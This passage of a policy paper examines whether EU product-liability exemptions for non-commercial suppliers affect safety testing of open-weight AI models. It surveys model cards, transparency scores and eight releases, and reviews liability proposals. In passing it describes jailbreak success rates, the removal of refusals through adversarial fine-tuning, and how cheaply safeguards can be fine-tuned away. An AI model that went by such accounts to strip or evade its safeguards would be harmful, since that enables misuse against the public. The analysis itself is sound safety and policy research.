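Negligence claims put little pressure on blood banks, because courts often judged each one by the usual practice of the others. A blood bank that neglected a precaution did not look careless if the whole industry neglected it too. The Colorado Supreme Court moved away from this approach in *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), where it let a patient with HIV argue that the industry's standards were deficient. Open-weight developers could benefit from the same deference if courts measure reasonable care by what other laboratories do, since some laboratories publish models with hardly any safety tests.

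European law has treated blood suppliers more strictly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court applied the 1985 product liability rules to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. It held the public blood service strictly liable, even for infections from a period when no test for the virus existed. The development-risk defence failed because the risk was known. The blood service went on supplying hospitals, but it was a public body with a duty to supply them and could hardly have stopped. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a university would do if it were free to stop.

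An ordinary blood donation can infect only a few people. Pooled plasma is a better comparison for model weights, since one infected donor could contaminate medicine for many patients. But blood banks and manufacturers keep records that help them trace a product and recall what patients have not yet used, whereas a developer often doesn't know who has copies of its weights. Blood suppliers also charge hospitals for their work, even when donors are unpaid. They can raise that charge to pay for a new test, while a developer that gives its model away has to find the money elsewhere.

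## Observation: safety work in actual open-weight releases

Developers publish technical reports and model cards with their weights, so researchers can compare the safety work that companies and non-commercial developers report. They cannot yet compare AI developers before and after a change in liability, as economists have done for doctors and aircraft. If universities and nonprofits reported much less safety work than companies, that would fit the incentive hypothesis but would not prove it. Developers may also have run tests that they didn't report.

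### The most downloaded models

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of popular models for five kinds of safeguard. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face by mid-October. They examined the most popular model or model family from each.

Six of the ten developers reported curating their training data for safety, in descriptions ranging from a sentence to a full section. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after deliberate changes to the weights. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages or making copies traceable. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have also published separate filters that screen a model's inputs and answers, but Casper and colleagues left these out because users can switch them off.

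Nine of the ten developers are companies. The exception is a group at Renmin University of China, which mentions none of the five safeguards in its documentation for LLaDA-8B. But DeepSeek, LG and Z.AI mentioned none either, and one university is too few to compare with nine companies. The difference between American and Asian developers is clearer. All five American developers reported safety curation, but only one of the five Asian developers, Alibaba, did.

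A developer's safety practice can also change quickly while its commercial status stays the same. Z.AI mentioned none of the safeguards in its 2025 report on GLM-4.5, but in 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI was worried about attackers, so the staged release was more likely a response to the newer model's greater ability than to any change in the company's exposure to liability claims.

### Model cards

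*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85% stated a licence. About 75% had some safety-specific content, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer restricts or forbids.

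The figure for safety content is probably too high, because the study searched for keywords. It found a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256 cards. A keyword counts whether the card reports a test result or only warns that the model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on such general warnings and do not explain how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

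The amount of safety wording depended mostly on the developer. Meta and Google used many safety terms and Alibaba used few, while download counts explained less than 1% of the variation. If integrators pressed developers for safety documents, more popular models should have better ones, so this result counts against that idea. It is not decisive, because download counts mix businesses with hobbyists, and a business can ask for documents privately.

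Older studies covered many more models, most of them obscure. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues found that developers often did not describe their models' limitations and evaluation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers 64,116 cards from before 2025 that had a section on risks. About 85% of these cards contained no substantive information about risks, compared with 8% of the 4,546 such cards in a snapshot up to 2022.

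One plausible reason for the deterioration is that many newcomers uploaded models and left that part of the standard template empty. If they were mostly hobbyists, the people most likely to be exempt from the Product Liability Directive also document their models worst. But neither study separates commercial from non-commercial uploaders, and many of these models may have had almost no users.

### Transparency scores

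*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known ranking of developers, covers only companies. It scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the index had become more demanding.

Companies that published the weights of their flagship model scored higher on average than those that did not. Among those that published, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. All five are companies, so commercial status cannot explain the gap.

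The type of customer may explain some of the difference in scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits Tsoy's argument that business customers give a supplier a reason to invest in safety. But companies that wrote their own report for the index also scored considerably higher than those that left the work to the researchers, so the scores partly measure willingness to take part.

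A high score also doesn't show that a company did careful safety work, because only ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. Others cover topics such as water use and the company's organisation chart. The index scores each company on one flagship model, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's as o3, which has no public weights. OpenAI therefore got no credit for its tests of gpt-oss.

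Developers have no common standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two models from that year. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, which it kept on its own servers, might help people make biological or other weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined ability benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

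### Eight releases compared

Developers report two main kinds of safety test. A refusal test measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Some of these tests include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass refusals. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help with such requests if it did not refuse. For open-weight models, capability tests are more informative because users can remove the refusals.

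The table compares three releases from nonprofits or public institutions with five from companies. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that allow almost any use.

| Release | Supplier | Main income | Safety tests reported | Documentation | Licence limits | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, nonprofit | Donations and grants | Refusals and jailbreaks | Report, training data and code | Apache 2.0, with guidelines on responsible use | Anyone can inspect the training data |
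| Deep Ignorance models (2025) | EleutherAI, nonprofit | Donations and grants | Knowledge of biological threats, including after hostile fine-tuning | Research paper | Apache 2.0 | UK AI Security Institute took part in the research |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public universities | Public money | Toxicity, bias and jailbreaks | Report, training data and code | Apache 2.0, but users must cover claims against the universities | Anyone can inspect the training data |
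| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI, company | Subscriptions and API access | Biology and hacking ability after hostile fine-tuning; refusals | Model card and research paper | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Three expert groups reviewed the test method |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Mistral, company | API access and business contracts | Refusal of malicious hacking requests | Model card; full report promised | Own licence, which restricts selling hosting | Security companies tried a preview |
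| Ergo (2026) | Amazon, company | Cloud services and retail | Unclear | Model card and announcement | Own licence | Independent ability benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek, company | A hedge fund's backing and API access | Refusals and jailbreaks, published after release | Report and journal article | MIT | Journal reviewers, after release |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI, company | Investors, subscriptions and API access | Jailbreaks | Report | MIT, but the largest businesses must display its name | A competitor tested its successor |

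In this small sample, the non-commercial developers did not do less safety work than the companies. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities published their training data, which lets outsiders check what a model learned and whether the developer removed dangerous material. Companies seldom publish theirs. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information on the training data of Mistral's previous large model. But publishing the data doesn't show how dangerous the model is, and OpenAI reported far more about that than the Allen Institute or the Swiss universities did.

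The companies also differ widely from one another. Mistral measured how often six open-weight models, all made by companies, refused malicious requests related to hacking. Its own Large 4 refused about 97% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 94%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51%. Mistral had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got an even worse result for an earlier DeepSeek model. It reported in September 2025 that a common jailbreak made DeepSeek's R1-0528 comply with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

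A staged release lets outsiders test a model before its weights are published, but the model can change during testing. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral planned to test the model with developers, security experts and government authorities for about three weeks before publishing the weights. Mistral continued to train the model during those weeks, and its score on a test of computer tasks rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the first version therefore tested a less capable model than the one Mistral published.

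Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, a change of mind from a year earlier, when its cloud chief said he would not give away a model that had cost billions. Amazon mainly promotes Ergo's coding ability, speed and price. It knows how to run safety tests, because it previously tested Nova 2.0 Lite, which customers can use only on Amazon's servers, for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. But Ergo is too new for a fair comparison of safety documents.

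Several of the licence limits have little to do with safety. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German news site, explains that Large 4 is free unless the user sells model hosting, which is Mistral's own business. Moonshot's condition for large businesses brings Moonshot publicity. The Swiss universities protect themselves by requiring users to cover third-party claims arising from their use of Apertus. If an injured patient sued them, the universities could try to recover the money from the company that had built the model into its app.

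### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the strongest example from a company. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI staff played the part of a capable attacker. They removed the model's tendency to refuse and then trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests that require breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

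They compared the results with OpenAI's High capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The modified gpt-oss did not reach it in either field, and it did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered on its own servers. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biological tasks, but not by enough to add to what attackers could already do with downloadable models.

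OpenAI's test could only estimate the worst case, not set an upper limit, because an attacker may later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. Comparing a model with what people can already download also makes one developer's standard depend on everyone else's. If a careless laboratory publishes a dangerous model, the next release adds less danger and becomes easier to justify. Courts had the same problem when they judged blood banks by industry practice.

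OpenAI asked three independent groups of experts to review its method and adopted many of their recommendations. It made the final decision itself and would have been free to publish even if the results had been worse.

### EleutherAI's filtered training data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that began as an online community of volunteers, worked with partners including the UK government's AI Security Institute to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports the results of training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that included material about biological threats and some on data that didn't.

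Their filter used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might be dangerous, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. Keeping the computation this low meant that the filter also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best of those added safeguards survive only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders attack them.

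Filtering does not help if the user supplies the missing knowledge. A filtered model could still answer questions about a relevant textbook or scientific paper when given the text, and an attacker can connect an open-weight model to a search engine. The filtered models were also small, so the method may work less well on a model with a trillion parameters, which might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

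OpenAI measured how dangerous its model could become, while EleutherAI looked for a way to make any model less dangerous. Companies can copy EleutherAI's method without paying for it. Supporters of the protection hypothesis have this benefit in mind, but it is also a reason companies may invest too little in such research. Casper and colleagues think private developers have limited incentives to work on robust safeguards.

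### How much care a developer can take

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with enough effort, so a developer can make misuse harder but cannot prevent it. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a small model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker also has to find suitable training material.

The ability to remove safeguards matters much more for some kinds of harm than for others. A patient who asks a health app about back pain does not tamper with the model, so training it to ask about kidney disease protects that patient as well as it would if the model ran on the developer's own servers. A criminal who wants help with malware will look for a version without safeguards. The Directive mostly concerns injuries to ordinary people, and a developer's care can still prevent many of these.

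To guard against deliberate misuse, the developer has to rely on decisions that users cannot easily reverse, such as which data to train on and whether to publish the weights. Filtering training data seems to work best for removing knowledge of whole scientific fields. It works less well for removing a general willingness to answer toxic requests, which a model can quickly relearn. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter out because people need much the same knowledge to defend a computer system as to attack it.

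A developer's tests may also be a poor guide to how later versions of its model behave. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for other purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage. An app company that fine-tunes a carefully tested model therefore has to test it again. The original developer can warn about this in its model card but cannot test every possible modification.

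These precautions also differ greatly in cost. Almost any laboratory can write a specific warning, and filtering adds little to the cost of training. Hostile fine-tuning, which imitates a skilled attacker, requires specialists and a lot of computing power, particularly for a very large model. If courts treated OpenAI's tests as the minimum for reasonable care, few universities could meet the standard. Courts could more realistically expect filtering and clear warnings from everyone who trains a large model, and hostile fine-tuning only from developers of the most capable models.

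### Liability and the other differences

These differences cannot show how the commercial-status exemption affects safety work, because the exemption did not yet apply. Ergo, the newest release in the table, appeared eight days before the Directive's start date. Some companies may have begun to prepare after the EU adopted the Directive in 2024, but their published safety work does not show whether they did any of their testing for that reason.

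Commercial status also correlates with other factors that could affect safety work. The largest non-commercial model in the table, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters, while Mistral Large 4, Ergo and Kimi K2 each have about a trillion. Developers have less reason to test whether a smaller, weaker model could help someone make a weapon, regardless of liability. Companies usually have more money for such tests and more customers who may ask for them. The contrast between American and Chinese companies suggests that a developer's home country matters too.

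Surveys of releases also miss every model that a developer decided not to publish. Suppose a university trains a good medical model and withholds it for fear of claims. The protection hypothesis is mainly about such cases, but Casper's and Chae's samples could not have included a model that never appeared on Hugging Face. The surveys would also miss an exempt developer that cancelled a release because its own tests had gone badly, which is the kind of care that the incentive hypothesis predicts will become rarer.

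Published documents could even be misleading about how liability affects testing. A company that fears lawsuits may test more but publish less, because claimants can use test reports against it. Researchers who counted only public reports would then conclude that liability had made the company less careful. An exempt university can publish embarrassing results at less risk, so its fuller documentation would not prove that it had tested more.

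A better study would follow the same developers from before December 2026 to several years after. A nonprofit that starts to sell hosting would be especially useful to observe, because it would probably lose the exemption. Researchers could make up for unpublished tests by running their own safety tests on the weights of each release, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation. They would still have to separate the Directive's effect from that of the AI Act, because the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months before the Directive began to apply.

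## Surveys and statements: what developers say liability does

Developers' own statements at least show how they expect to respond to a different law, which published models cannot show. Many open-source organisations made such statements while the EU was writing the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. They were mostly thinking of ordinary software, but like open-weight developers they give their work away, and they feared the EU would treat them as commercial suppliers.

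### The campaign of 2023

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act. Recital 10 of the draft exempted open-source projects "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity", the phrase that now appears in Article 2(2) of the Directive. The exemption was narrow because a supplier could count as commercial if it charged for technical support or ran a platform that earned money from other services.

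The Eclipse Foundation, a Belgian nonprofit association with hundreds of business members, gives away the software from more than 400 projects. In *European Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), it assumed that the draft act would cover these projects, because employees of its members write much of the code and businesses use the results. A month later, in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), Mike Milinkovich, who led the foundation, described what he called hypothetical scenarios under liability: developers outside Europe would forbid the use of their software there, small European projects would shut down, European companies would contribute less, and Eclipse would have to buy a very large insurance policy.

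The Python Software Foundation, an American charity, distributes the Python programming language and hosts a large library of packages for it. In *The EU's Proposed CRA Law May Have Unintended Consequences* (2023), it warned that the potential costs would make it "impossible in practice" to keep supplying either to the European public. It also argued that holding every upstream developer liable would make software less secure, because fewer volunteers would share code and fixes. Six days later, the Eclipse Foundation (2023) and 11 other organisations sent lawmakers an open letter predicting a "chilling effect" on open-source development worldwide.

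The legal analysis behind some of these warnings was shaky. In *Product Liability Directive*, from March 2023, Milinkovich corrected his earlier claim by attributing the liability to the draft Directive instead of the Cyber Resilience Act. He also concluded that a foundation with no presence in Europe would not be liable, which would have left the Python Software Foundation with little to fear. That conclusion was probably wrong, since the final Directive lets victims claim from a foreign manufacturer as well as its importer, but he had studied the draft for only a couple of weeks and asked readers to correct him. A small laboratory deciding whether to publish a model may have to rely on a similar reading, so its beliefs about the law could affect its decision more than the law itself does.

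### What lawmakers changed

The foundations got much of what they wanted. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on the Cyber Resilience Act on 30 November 2023, according to European Sources Online. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reproduces a revised recital under which charging for support no longer counts as commercial if the fee only covers costs. Lawmakers also created a category of "steward" with lighter obligations, and clarified that supplying open-source software without monetising it is not a commercial activity.

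In *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), Eclipse wrote that lawmakers had listened to the open-source community. The Python Software Foundation welcomed the new text in *EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024). Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs raised early concerns in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* and later added a note that the final text was addressing them.

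These changes make it impossible to check the predictions against the law that prompted them. Europeans can still download Python, but the law largely exempts its foundation, so this does not show whether the foundation would have left Europe without the exemption.

The Directive would be a better test because lawmakers changed its exemption less. Article 2(2) still contains the words "outside the course of a commercial activity", which Milinkovich had complained made the exemption useless in practice. Lawmakers did add reassurances about nonprofits and open repositories in recital 14. But the Directive is only now taking effect, so it is too early to look for withdrawals.

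The foundations also had an incentive to predict the worst, since a warning took little effort and might win an exemption. Their fears may still have been sincere. The Python Software Foundation, for example, earned nothing from the companies that built products with Python, so it had no sales revenue to pay damages with.

### More testing or fewer releases

In its January 2023 analysis, Eclipse said the draft Cyber Resilience Act would require it to do a lot of extra safety work. It would have to assess and document the security risks of every release, and its projects make several hundred releases a year. It would also have to list the components in each product and introduce regular security tests, "a whole class of testing" that it did not then require of its projects. Eclipse feared that these requirements would cripple it, but it also expected them to make it test more.

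That analysis covered regulatory duties and explicitly excluded liability. When Milinkovich discussed liability in February, he predicted closures, insurance and bans on European use, but did not mention extra testing. This contrast suggests that a specific duty to test may lead to more safety work than the threat of damages. However, this is only one person's forecast, and he was arguing against both the regulatory duties and liability.

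Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, expected worse documentation. In December 2023 its developers voted for a statement predicting that developers and companies would "downplay security issues" because calling something a security issue would have legal consequences (*General Resolution* (2023)). An AI developer might likewise avoid recording a bad test result that a claimant could use in court. However, Debian was predicting what others would do, and it repeated its own promise not to hide problems.

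The statement Debian's members adopted beat a milder one by 72 votes to 67. The milder one welcomed the laws' aims and asked for clearer protection for non-commercial developers. A third proposal, to exempt all free and open-source software whether commercial or not, lost to both. Only 163 of about 1,000 eligible members voted, according to Debian's *Statement about the EU Legislation 'Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive'*.

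The winning statement also objected that Debian cannot feasibly tell which software is commercial, because it does not track who employs its contributors or funds the projects it uses. Integrators of open-weight models could have the same difficulty. A company that builds on a fine-tuned model from an unknown uploader may not know whether anyone shares its liability.

Eclipse, the Python Software Foundation and Debian did not say that fear of lawsuits made them test their software, or that they would test less if exempt. The incentive hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but an organisation asking for an exemption is unlikely to admit it. It has every reason to announce withdrawals, which the protection hypothesis predicts. Public statements will therefore tend to support the protection hypothesis even if it is wrong.

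### The Linux Foundation's surveys

Individual developers who answer a survey have less to gain from exaggerating. In a January 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 843 people, about two-thirds knew little or nothing about the Cyber Resilience Act (Lawson, 2026, *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*).

The survey included 109 non-commercial developers. When asked whether the Act made them reconsider contributing to open source, 58% said they would carry on as usual and 22% said they were concerned but would continue for now. Only 6% (six or seven people) were thinking of contributing less or stopping, compared with 5% of 126 a year earlier. The possible answers covered only whether people would contribute, so developers could not report plans to test more or less.

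Of these developers, 61% were unsure whether the Act could affect them and 13% believed that it might, though it excludes non-commercial development. When asked, 59% said that clear information would reassure them. An exemption may do little for developers who do not know they have it, as with the food donors who had never heard of their legal protection.

The survey is a poor guide to what would have happened under the 2022 draft, because lawmakers had added the protections before it was conducted. It also concerns security regulation rather than strict liability, which might frighten developers more. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents from its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, so it probably missed people who had already given up open-source work. A smaller French survey, inno³'s *CRA and Open Source*, found marked concern about the Act's effects, but only about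 half of its 70 respondents finished it.

The Linux Foundation is not neutral either. Its European branch signed the 2023 open letter. Lawson thanks Mirko Boehm among her reviewers and colleagues, and Techzine's *'Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so'* describes him as a little proud of influencing the Act's wording. Still, the small number of developers thinking of leaving does not strengthen the campaign's warnings.

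Eclipse was more hopeful in December 2023. It predicted that manufacturers using open-source components would have to meet the Act's security requirements, which would put pressure on the projects to improve their processes. Ideally, the manufacturers would also help pay for the improvements. The Linux Foundation's surveys, in which about 200 manufacturers answered these questions each year, show little sign of this so far.

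| What manufacturers said about open-source components | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly assess the projects' security practices | 38% | 34% |
| Usually wait for the project to fix a vulnerability | 46% | 51% |
| Already send security fixes back to the projects | 16% | 19% |
| Plan to send fixes back once the Act applies | 22% | 22% |

The changes are small enough to be due to chance, and many manufacturers may be waiting because most of their duties do not apply until December 2027. Still, in 2026, two years after the agreement on the Act, only about a third regularly checked the security practices of the projects they relied on. This suggests that being liable for an exempt developer's model may not be enough to make integrators test it.

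Vulnerability records are harder to interpret. Lawson found that the number of vulnerabilities published for some 14,000 open-source projects was 394% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. She lists audits prompted by the Act as one possible cause and better scanning by AI tools as another. AI tools improved so much during that year that the increase is only weak evidence of the Act's effect.

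Lawson also found that projects with more contributing organisations tend to have better security, with a correlation of 0.57 on one measure. This somewhat supports the fear that software would become less secure if liability drove contributors away. But important projects may attract both more contributors and more attention to security, so losing a few contributors might not make software less secure.

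### Positions on open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. GitHub (2024), a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts open-source projects, replied that the available evidence of added risk did not justify government restrictions. It wanted regulators to focus on finished AI systems instead of models, and it wanted the government to fund research on evaluating AI.

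GitHub accepted that open weights add some risk of deliberate misuse, because users can run the models without filters or monitoring. It saw no added risk from careless use, and argued that openness could even reduce that risk, because good documentation helps integrators choose suitable models. The health app's advice on ibuprofen is an example of careless use, where GitHub's argument depends on documentation that many open-weight developers do not provide.

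Hugging Face recommended that developers publicly disclose biases and vulnerabilities as they find them. It also said that publishing test data is usually good for safety. These recommendations have had limited effect on its own platform, where many model cards contain nothing substantive about risks.

Hugging Face also told the agency that socially responsible projects to build open reproductions of closed models take longer, because their developers address legal and ethical concerns before release. By this account, legal concerns make developers slower and more careful but do not drive them away. But Hugging Face did not separate liability from other legal concerns, and, like GitHub, it benefits when developers publish more.

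### Models withheld from Europe

Some AI companies have gone beyond warnings and kept open-weight models out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, Meta's terms did not grant rights to the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could still use the text-only versions.

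Product liability was probably not the main reason. Meta made the announcement before the EU adopted the Directive, and a month after European privacy regulators led it to pause plans to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. The terms also let Europeans use products that other companies built with the multimodal models. Those users could be injured and make claims, so a company worried mainly about product liability would have had reason to exclude them too.

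The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video-generation model published in December 2024. The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom or South Korea, so it cannot explain the whole exclusion. An exemption for non-commercial suppliers would also be unlikely to change either company's decision.

A regional ban in a licence does not stop people in that region from obtaining the weights. If someone in Spain downloads a copy in breach of the licence and is injured, a court would have to decide whether the developer had placed the model on the EU market.

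## Proposals: other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers do not have to choose between the EU's exemption and strict liability for everyone. They could also protect suppliers according to the purpose of their work, the tests they run or the size of their models. Three imaginary suppliers show how much the choice matters:

- a university that publishes a small language model, trained on a research grant;
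- a foundation with an income of $100 million a year that publishes one of the most capable open-weight models, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations;
- a company with revenue of $200 million a year that gives away weights trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and sells hosting for them.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the university and the foundation are probably exempt, and the company is strictly liable for defects.

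### Leaving liability with integrators

Nobel and colleagues would keep this arrangement and leave integrators liable for the free models they build into their products. An integrator earns money from the product and can test it in its final form. Nobel and colleagues would also match liability to an organisation's resources. Companies such as Meta and NVIDIA would bear full responsibility, while small organisations and universities would get some protection. A wealthy foundation might then lose protection that the Directive gives it.

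Choi thinks it is impractical to put the whole burden on the companies that sell finished software. He cites audits of 1,067 codebases, of which 96% contained open-source code and 74% had high-risk vulnerabilities. But American courts have rarely held software vendors liable, so the audits do not show how vendors would behave under the Directive. A health-app company also has an easier task than most vendors, because it may use hundreds of software packages but only one or two AI models. The arrangement still does not cover people who run the model on their own computers.

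### Research under controlled access

Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, would replace broad exemptions with a narrow safe harbour. To qualify, a supplier must:

- be a nonprofit organisation;
- have scientific research, not product development, as its primary purpose;
- release everything for non-commercial use, under licences that bind later versions to the same terms;
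- give access only to verified researchers.

Atkinson is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and broken contracts, but lawmakers could use his conditions to decide who is exempt from product liability. Their main advantage is that they require the supplier to control access before release, while it still can. He doubts that a ban on military or commercial use would deter many researchers.

However, no open-weight model could meet the last condition, because anyone can download one. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and the Swiss universities' Apertus would both fail. The university in the example would have to vet every recipient or accept liability, and vetting may not stop the weights from spreading. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Atkinson concedes that his approach could make open development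 prohibitively expensive, but he thinks supporters of open development have not shown that its benefits outweigh its risks. Groups that fail his conditions could ask "an appropriate democratic body" for an exemption, though he does not name one.

### Donors, platforms and academic exchange

Choi proposes separate rules for people who donate code, for the platforms that host it and for academic exchange. Donors would be liable for negligence, but he doesn't settle on a standard of care. Lawmakers who think there is too little free code could follow the law on donated food and hold donors liable only for gross negligence. Lawmakers who are more worried about bad code could require ordinary care or the care customary among professionals. The professional standard was weak for blood banks and could be as weak for open-weight models.

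Choi would give hosting platforms duties of their own, such as verifying contributors' identities, scanning uploads and flagging abandoned projects. The attack on XZ Utils shows the kind of risk these duties are meant to reduce. One unpaid volunteer maintained this compression tool, which runs on hundreds of millions of computers. From 2021, attackers using false names gained his trust and took over much of the work, and in 2024 they hid a backdoor in an update. Another volunteer happened to notice it before it spread widely. Choi argues that a platform can make such checks more cheaply than victims can sue thousands of contributors individually. Atkinson would also have platforms require a comprehensive model card for every generative model and remove models whose uploaders refuse to supply one.

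Platforms can do some of this already. Özcan and colleagues report that a commercial scanner connected to Hugging Face has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. But scanning a file for security flaws will not show whether a model gives dangerous advice about painkillers. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, far too many for people to examine individually. Platforms could concentrate on the most downloaded models. Choi would similarly require more than one maintainer only for software that has become critical.

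His safe harbour for speech would protect genuine academic exchange. Researchers would publish on platforms reserved for research, and only people with credentials would have access where safety is critical. The university could avoid liability by putting its weights on such a platform instead of Hugging Face. This is less restrictive than Atkinson's rule, because only the more dangerous models would need vetted users. Weights are easy to copy, though, so a separate platform would mostly prevent businesses from using an academic model by accident.

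### Shields graded by risk

Wong (2025) assesses several ways to govern open models in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper for R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government. She recommends liability shields that vary with risk, voluntary federal guidelines, and public–private partnerships to develop better tests. R Street's *Open-Source AI in America* proposes offering the shields especially to lower-risk projects.

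Grading protection by risk has an advantage over exempting non-commercial suppliers, because giving a model away does not make it safe. The university's small model would probably receive a strong shield and the foundation's highly capable one a weak shield or none, although the Directive treats them alike. The company might even gain protection if its model were harmless enough.

A general-purpose model is hard to grade for risk before anyone has used it. A small model cannot help much with a biological weapon, but it can still produce harmful medical advice, such as recommending ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease. Someone may also fine-tune a low-risk model for a high-risk purpose. If the grade depended on the developer's own test results, a developer that tested thoroughly could find more dangers and so get less protection from liability than one that barely tested.

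### Protection earned by testing

A different kind of safe harbour would reward developers for doing the tests. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, proposed one that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, supervised by the government, would certify developers that met their safety standards, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the model. Ohio has had a comparable rule for data breaches since 2018. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against claims that its security was inadequate.

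Exempt developers now have little reason to test, and this rule would give them one. It should lead them to take ordinary care, as negligence does in the worked example, but they would know in advance which tests were enough. Test records would also be more useful to them, because they would need the records to claim protection. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's stewards, developers would lose their protection if they neglected their duties.

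Lawmakers would have to choose the conditions. One could be staged release, which the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends. The developer first offers controlled access and publishes the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. A foundation could afford this more easily than a university, which might have to run servers for outsiders for months. Another condition could protect outside testers, because Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put up legal or technical obstacles to good-faith testing of their safeguards.

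Choi warns that rewarding compliance works only where mature safety codes exist. Food safety has such codes, but software developers still disagree about good practice. The same is true of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how well the various safeguards will work. A developer that had passed the required tests would also have no legal reason to investigate an odd result. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by withdrawing protection from a developer that knew of a serious danger and did not disclose it.

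### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they are commercial. They must publish a transparency report when they release the model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not exempt open-weight models, since making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it.

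Such thresholds are easy to check and spare small developers the paperwork. New York's similar RAISE Act also drew a line by type of developer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not apply to universities engaged in academic research.

SB 53 would not apply to any of the three suppliers in the example. Even the foundation's model is below its threshold, though well above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Victims cannot claim damages under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Nobel and colleagues regard SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a warning against going further. It would have made developers accountable for versions of their models that others had modified.

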